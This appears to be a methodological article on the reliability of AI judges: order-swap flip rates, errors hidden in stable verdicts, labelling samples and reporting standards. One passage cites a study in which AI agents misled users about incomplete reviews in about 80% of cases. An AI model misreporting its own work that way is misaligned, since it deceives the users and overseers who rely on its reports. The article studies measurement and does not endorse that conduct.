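Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero in March and April 2026. Accuracy, kappa and flip rates all changed with the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
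| RewardBench (known winners) | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |

The judges performed almost the same on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench, so their rankings changed a lot. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top on all three benchmarks.

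Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap of 34–41 percentage points between accuracy and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, an accuracy of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. The accuracy figures leave out pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and a judge that rarely calls a tie would get most of those pairs wrong.

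In the paper's figures for individual judges, ten of 17 changed their verdicts after a swap at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, though the paper's text gives the count as seven of 16. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench, about 2% of the time compared with 4% on MT-Bench.

The next table puts these flip rates and error rates into the two-call formulas for four judges, with MT-Bench first and JudgeBench second.

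| Judge | Error rate | Flip rate | Hidden share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% / 4.4% | 3.8% / 2.2% | 88% / 75% | 0.55 / 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% / 16.9% | 12.3% / 16.4% | 63% / 51% | 0.65 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.9% / 33.6% | 7.7% / 25.3% | 76% / 62% | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.0% / 35.5% | 18.9% / 36.7% | 50% / 48% | 0.69 / 0.62 |

Llama's AUROC hardly changes between the benchmarks, although its error rate doubles and its flip rate more than triples. Qwen's flip rate also doubles, but its AUROC falls. AUROC alone doesn't show these changes in error and flip rates. The figures are approximate, and Opus made only about 15 errors on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench flip rates seem to include pairs that humans called a tie, where judges probably flip more, so the true hidden shares on MT-Bench may be higher.

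Norman and colleagues call it the consistency–bias paradox when a judge is highly repeatable but strongly biased towards one position. They found it in two judges, Qwen 3 8B, with its 19-point bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and its choices were 12.5 points away from an even split.

The bias figures don't quite fit the flip rates. If a judge chooses between two options with no ties, the share of choices for either position can differ from 50% by at most half the flip rate, because every stable pair contributes one choice of each position. That limit is 9.5 points for Qwen and 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias figures may exceed it because of ties or a difference between the two tests. The flip rate is safer for estimating hidden errors.

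### Reliability coefficients and the choice of items

Norman and colleagues measure repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha therefore depends on the mix of verdicts. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts between two runs. Alpha is about 0.90 if the judge gives each of two verdicts half of the time, but about 0.47 if it calls 95% of replies safe and 5% unsafe, because chance disagreement is then much lower.

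Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested a similar effect for coefficients borrowed from educational testing. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Because Zhu had decided which claims went into each answer, the gold labels had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each claim on its checklist. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those answers were wrong.

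Almost all of the judge's errors came from accepting missing claims. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its overall error rate of 4.72% therefore depends on the mix of claims, about 55% of which were present. At the same rates of wrong acceptance and rejection, the overall error rate would be roughly 2% if 80% of the claims were present and 8% if only 20% were.

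Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient between roughly 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. Here the items are the ten claims, and they rank answers instead of people. A reader could easily mistake KR-20 for the judge's reliability, but calculating it doesn't involve asking the judge twice. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels, so a perfect judge would have scored about the same as this one, which had a 4.72% error rate.

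The match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but the errors clustered within answers, which raised it. To separate the causes, Zhu simulated sets of answers with different amounts of variation in quality, keeping the error rate at 4.72%.

| Variation in quality between answers | None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

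The choice of answers alone moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Doubling the error rate could also leave it almost unchanged. It was 0.451 for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time and 0.457 for one that was wrong 20% of the time on a more varied set of answers.

Zhu found the same problem in two statistics meant for pass-or-fail decisions. The judge's decisions matched those based on the gold labels 90–96% of the time, depending on the pass mark. A dependability index was 0.52–0.74 for the judge and 0.54–0.68 for the gold labels. Estimated classification accuracy was 0.75–0.85 for the gold labels, although their true accuracy is 1 by definition. Both statistics count the choice of checklist items as a source of error, so even a perfect judge gets a mediocre score.

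Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient on the gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are close, as they were here, the coefficient describes the items more than the judge. The test requires gold labels, but anyone who has them can also report the judge's error rate directly.

### Which measures can be compared

Two checks on the same deployed verdicts share a base error rate and a set of items, so none of these distortions affects the comparison. Comparisons between judges or datasets need more care:

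| Measure | When it can be compared across judges or datasets |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Same items and same kind of check |
| Error rates on flipped and stable verdicts, and their ratio | Similar base error rates |
| Hidden share | Same number of calls, with the share of items flagged reported next to it |
| AUROC of a separate check | Similar mix of easy and hard items, or averaged over groups |
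| AUROC of a two-call, two-option check | Only alongside the flip rate and base error rate, which determine it |
| Selective accuracy, AURC, AUGRC | Similar base error rates and, for selective accuracy, the same coverage |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Similar base error rates and the same positive class |
| Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, KR-20 | Same items |

Judges sometimes keep similar rankings on a new dataset even though their scores change. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven judges picked the right answer in both answer orders on six benchmarks. The rankings were similar across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. They were identical on JudgeBench and a version of it designed to trigger judges' biases, but the average score was 31 points lower on the modified version. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 51 points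 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15. The seven judges differed widely in ability, which makes a stable ranking more likely than among the closely matched judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench.

The number of errors that get past the check is more useful for choosing a judge than any of the ratios. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest hidden share of the four judges above (75%) and Qwen 3 8B the lowest (48%). But with Opus, about 3 stable errors per 100 pairs would get past the check and 2 pairs would go to a reviewer, while with Qwen, 17 errors would get past and 37 pairs would go to a reviewer.

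## Estimating the measures from labelled samples and reporting them

Most of the hidden shares so far came from full sets of gold labels, published error rates or assumptions. Someone using a judge on new data has to estimate the hidden share from a small sample of labels, and the choice of which items to label matters a great deal.

In the example of 1,000 pairs, the swap check flips 120 verdicts, and arithmetic alone gives 60 errors among them. If q is the error rate on the 880 stable pairs, then:

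hidden share = 880 × q ÷ (880 × q + 60)

The flip rate gives no information about q. Without labels on stable pairs, the hidden share could be anything from 0% to 94%.

### Labelling only the flagged items

People usually send flipped verdicts to a human reviewer and keep the reviewer's decisions as gold labels. This corrects errors but doesn't measure the hidden share, because the review doesn't reduce the uncertainty in q. In a two-call check with two options, the labels don't improve the count of errors on flipped pairs either, because that count is already known.

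Adding a few stable pairs and pooling all the labels can be worse, because the wrong estimate looks believable. Suppose the reviewer also labels 88 random stable pairs and finds 9 errors. The 208 labels contain 69 errors, of which the check flagged 60, so the flagged share seems to be 87% when it is really 40%. The check also seems to flag 43% of correct verdicts (60 of 139) when it really flags 7.1%.

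Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how it arises when people with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination. Leaving out the people who didn't get that examination overstates the share of sick people the test catches and understates the share of healthy people it clears. In the example, the fix is to count each labelled stable pair ten times, because it represents ten pairs. This turns 9 errors into 90.

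*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests examining a random sample of the people who tested negative, large enough to include a reasonable number who have the disease. In one of its examples, fewer than 2% of the people who tested negative (97 of 6,745) had the definitive examination. Examining a random sample can put some patients through an unnecessary procedure. Checking an AI judge this way takes rater time, about 12 to 17 hours for 100 pairs at the speeds Feng and colleagues measured.

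### How many stable verdicts to label

Because the flipped pairs need no labels for this purpose, all the labels can go to a random sample of the stable ones. Suppose a rater labels 100 of them and finds 10 errors. A standard way to get a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the observed error rate, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

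This gives an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. Putting both limits into the formula for the hidden share gives an interval of 45% to 72% around the estimate of 59%. The next table shows how the interval narrows if one in ten labelled pairs is always an error.

| Stable pairs labelled | Stable error rate | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3–21.4% | 39–76% |
| 100 | 5.5–17.4% | 45–72% |
| 200 | 6.6–14.9% | 49–69% |
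| 400 | 7.4–13.3% | 52–66% |

The last row is a little too wide for this batch, since the rater has then seen nearly half of the 880 pairs.

An alternative is to draw the 100 pairs from all 1,000, score one verdict on each, and estimate the hidden share from the base error rate. With 15 errors, the interval for that share would be 36–74%. Sampling only stable pairs helps more as the flip rate rises. The image judge qwen3.5 flipped on 60.9% of swaps, so a sample from all of its pairs would waste about 61 of every 100 labels on pairs that flipped.

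A small sample is enough to estimate the hidden share precisely when a judge rarely flips. If a judge flips on 1.8% of pairs, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, and a rater finds 24 errors in 100 stable verdicts, the hidden share is between 95% and 97%. The stable error rate is much less certain, at 17–33%, but it is more useful for deciding whether to trust the judge.

Finding no errors in a sample puts only an upper limit on the error rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. Zero errors in 100 stable verdicts would therefore put the upper limit on their error rate at about 3%. In the worked example, that limit allows up to 26 errors among the stable verdicts and a hidden share of up to 31%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which flipped on only 0.13%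 of items when Ayyagari repeated the prompts, the same result would allow a hidden share of up to 98%.

With more than two calls or more than two options, the flipped items need labels too. In the ten-call example with a majority vote, 670 verdicts are unanimous and contain 36 errors, while the other 330 contain 67. The estimate of the hidden share is most precise if each group gets labels in proportion to √((1 − q) ÷ q), where q is its error rate. In this example, about two thirds of the labels go to the unanimous verdicts, because errors are rarer there and estimating their number takes more labels. Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the split has to be based on a guess or a small pilot.

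### Weighting groups and resampling questions

A sample that covers some groups more heavily than others needs to be weighted. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audited the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with two rounds of review by language models. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. Other reviewers, who saw neither the labels nor the models' reports, then checked a sample of 90 of the remaining 1,400 tasks, which overrepresented those labelled as inconsistent.

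The reviewers found two wrong labels in 90 reviews, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both came from a group of 149 tasks, of which they had reviewed 25, so the weighted estimate is 149 × 2 ÷ 25, or about 12 wrong labels in 1,400 (0.85%). The paper warns that groups with no observed errors may still contain some. The reviewers checked 65 of the other 1,251 tasks and found no errors. If those 65 were an even sample, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 4.6% on the error rate, or nearly 60 more wrong labels.

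Errors on the same question also tend to occur together, so an interval that assumes independent verdicts is too narrow. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts on checklist claims, a rate of 4.72%. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be 3.8–5.8%. But the answers belonged to only 13 questions, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the errors. Zhu drew 13 questions at random with replacement, kept all the verdicts on each one, recalculated the error rate and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, as wide as the interval from roughly 400 independent verdicts.

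The same method works for the hidden share. For the finance study, it would mean resampling the 800 questions instead of the 23,170 observations. For a panel, the resampling also needs to keep the judges' votes on an item together. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when they ignored the judges' shared errors.

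An interval computed from the labelled sample does not account for the risk that the labelled items differ from the ones the judge will see next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested Mistral Large as a judge of two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. A rate of stable error measured on one model's answers could be badly wrong for another's, so the sample should include answers from every model under comparison.

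### When the gold label is wrong

A judge that repeats a verdict against the gold label may be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that an error rate measured against human labels describes disagreement with the annotators rather than with the truth. If the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the true rate is recoverable. With two options and annotators who are wrong a share h of the time in either direction, the correction is:

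true error rate = (measured error rate − h) ÷ (1 − 2h)

In the sample with 10 apparent errors in 100 stable pairs, correcting for annotators who are wrong 5% of the time would lower the stable error rate from 10% to 5.6% and the hidden share from 59% to 45%. If the annotators are wrong 10% of the time, the sample is consistent with a judge that makes no stable errors. But if the annotators and the judge make the same mistakes, as Dooskin suspected of the A/B test labels, the measured rate is already too low and the correction lowers it further.

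Several audits suggest how often disputed labels are wrong, though all of them used language models for at least part of the checking. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) picked out 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the test set of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels wrong. Models from at least two of three companies agreed on 118 of those, and models from all three agreed on 38. Three other models disagreed with the human label on 73–83% of the 191. That could mean the labels are wrong, or that models tend to agree with each other.

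The other two audits covered models answering questions, not judging. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the gold label. An automatic verifier, which two people checked on a sample of 50 questions, decided that the label was wrong in 23.8% of about 1,000 cases and right in 65.4%. Most of the rest were uncertain. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test of understanding images. On 8.9% of them, every readable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the label. The paper treats these questions only as candidates for review, because when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. When models agree on an answer that contradicts the label,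 that is a good reason to check the label, but the verifier in the cybersecurity audit usually decided that the label was right.

Rechecking only the pairs where the judge and the label disagree makes the judge look better than it is. Corrections can remove apparent errors, but the recheck misses pairs where the judge and the label are both wrong. A fairer check also relabels some of the agreements. For the 100 stable pairs, two more raters could label the 10 disagreements and a random 20 of the 90 agreements, with each sampled agreement counted 4.5 times. This takes 60 labels instead of the 200 needed to relabel every pair.

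Extra raters help in two ways. If each rater has an independent 10% chance of slipping on a clear-cut item, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. Their votes also show what kind of disagreement it is. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) separates label errors, unclear guidelines and judge errors, and sends each to a different remedy. With five raters, the votes on an apparent stable error might sort the cases like this:

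| Votes for the gold label | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | The judge is wrong | Count it as a stable error and improve the judge |
| 2 or 3 of 5 | The item is contested or the guideline is unclear | Report it separately and revise the guideline |
| 0 of 5 | The label is wrong | Correct the label |

Splits of 4–1 and 1–4 are harder to interpret because the single dissenting vote could be a slip. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, physicians were unanimous on all 12 of Jev's confident errors from a medical set, so those are probably real mistakes. Raters disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors from the other sets.

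Labels are sometimes too noisy to measure a good judge's error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared its best judges with human raters on two datasets. On one, the judge's agreement with the labels was well below the human level (a kappa of 0.753 against 0.920). On the other it was above it (0.620 against 0.562), so a sizeable part of the judge's apparent error there may come from the labels.

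### What recent studies report

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* supports its judge's reliability by reporting that all eight calls agreed in 91.1% of cases. It reports that agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, and resampling the eight verdicts gave an interval of 80.5–81.7%. That interval covers only the judge's variation between calls. Treating the 774 cases as independent gives about 77–83%, which still doesn't account for stable errors, the ones the judge repeats across calls.

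Part of the evidence doesn't depend on the judge, because software used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. The paper's appendix prints 17 example cases, chosen because the agent's own words make the verdict evident. It omits three combinations of task and verdict because no case was clear enough for a reader to agree on sight. Some of the verdicts are therefore open to dispute, and human labels on a random 100 of the 705 unanimous cases would give an estimate of how many.

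*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both consistency and error. Nine people scored 300 answers by GPT-2, a small early language model, from 0 to 100. Two locally run open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34.

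The paper's figures imply a minimum for the hidden share of error, though the paper doesn't calculate the share itself. LLaMA's scores differed from the human average by a mean of 27.7 points, or about 8,300 points in total over 300 answers. Its score changed on only eight answers. Even if all eight were wrong by the full 100 points, at least 90% of the total error would be in scores that never changed. For Qwen, the minimum is about 59%. LLaMA scored answers 23 points too high on average, and repeating the prompt can't reveal this bias.

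Bad labels are an unlikely explanation, since the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The correlation may be so high because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously poor. Tiwari calculated intervals by resampling the 300 answers, but resampling the 100 questions would have been safer because each question had three answers.

Yorke's Arena-Hard study is the most thorough on repeatability. Its flip rate is 21.2%, with an interval of 18.4–24.1% calculated by resampling whole prompts with all their runs. Yorke also ran GPT-4.1 with eight versions of the judging instructions, at least twice each. Only 26.4% of prompts kept the same outcome over all 17 runs.

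Versions that asked for a verdict without reasoning changed 2.0–7.0% of outcomes when repeated, compared with 17.7–21.2% for those that asked for reasoning. The lower flip rate is not enough reason to choose the versions without reasoning. They also called far more ties (41–53% of prompts against 18–21%), and without gold labels there is no way to tell whether they were more accurate or just repeated more of their errors. In one of the handful of prompts that Yorke could check directly, the judge preferred a program that failed all three of the examples supplied with the task to one that passed them, then reversed its verdict in a later repeat of the same setup.

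The table compares these studies with others that report some of the same measures.

| Study | Flip rate or consistency | Error against gold labels | Error by group | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Yes, eight calls | No | No | No |
| Yorke | Yes, repeats and reworded instructions | A few prompts only | No | No |
| Tiwari | Yes, three calls | Yes | No | No, but a minimum follows |
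| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Yes, order swap | Yes | No | No, but it follows approximately |
| *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* | As part of a risk score | Yes | Yes, for the half with the lowest risk | No, but it follows |
| Zhang and colleagues (answering questions, not judging) | Yes, reworded questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, 60% |

Two of the missing hidden shares can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 32.0% of swaps and was wrong on 53.7% of pairs in LLMBar, so its hidden share was about 70%. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, the panel was wrong on 34.3% of all Chatbot Arena items and on 19.5% of the half that SCUR rated safest. Accepting that half would let through 28% of the errors (0.5 × 19.5 ÷ 34.3).

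### A reporting list

Readers can interpret a consistency check if the study reports these details. The right-hand column uses the worked example, in which 100 randomly chosen stable pairs were labelled and the judge was wrong on 10.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The check and the number of calls | Order swap, two calls per pair, no ties |
| Verdicts the software couldn't read, and what happened to them | None |
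| Deployed verdict | Average over both orders |
| Flip rate | 12.0% (10.1–14.2%) |
| Coverage | 88.0% (85.8–89.9%) |
| Error rate on stable verdicts | 10.0% (5.5–17.4%) |
| Base error rate | 14.8% (10.9–21.3%) |
| Hidden share | 59% (45–72%) |
| Source of the labels | Three human raters per pair, who didn't see the judge's verdict; majority vote |

The intervals for the flip rate and coverage matter only for predicting results on new items, since the check has already covered all 1,000 pairs. The intervals for the base error rate and hidden share treat the flip rate as fixed. Allowing for uncertainty in the flip rate would widen the interval for the hidden share by only about 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty in that share comes from the 100 labels.

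Unreadable verdicts are on the list because they can distort every other figure on it. In Zhu's study, the judge's output was unusable for 30 of 210 answers, all from three questions, two of which lost every answer. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the software kept the judge's previous verdict when it couldn't read a new one. A consistency check that used this rule would count unreadable replies as stable verdicts.

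Other reporting schemes from 2026 cover parts of this list. The three fields that Zhang and colleagues propose are the closest. They include the error rate among accepted answers and the hidden share, but leave out the number of calls and the source of the labels. Yorke asks for the change in the total score and in individual outcomes when the instructions are replaced with alternatives, and again when each alternative is repeated unchanged. These measures describe instability well, but because they don't use labels, they can't give an error rate.

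The audit trail in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also includes how ties and unreadable outputs are handled, tests with swapped order and padded answers, and the correlation between repeated votes, but it doesn't separate errors on flipped verdicts from errors on stable ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model whose answers the judge grades, and Zhu recommends reporting separate rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. Either approach suits pass-or-fail judges better than a single error rate. Norman and colleagues publish accuracy, repeatability and position bias for each judge, and these are enough to estimate a hidden share when the judge has only two options.
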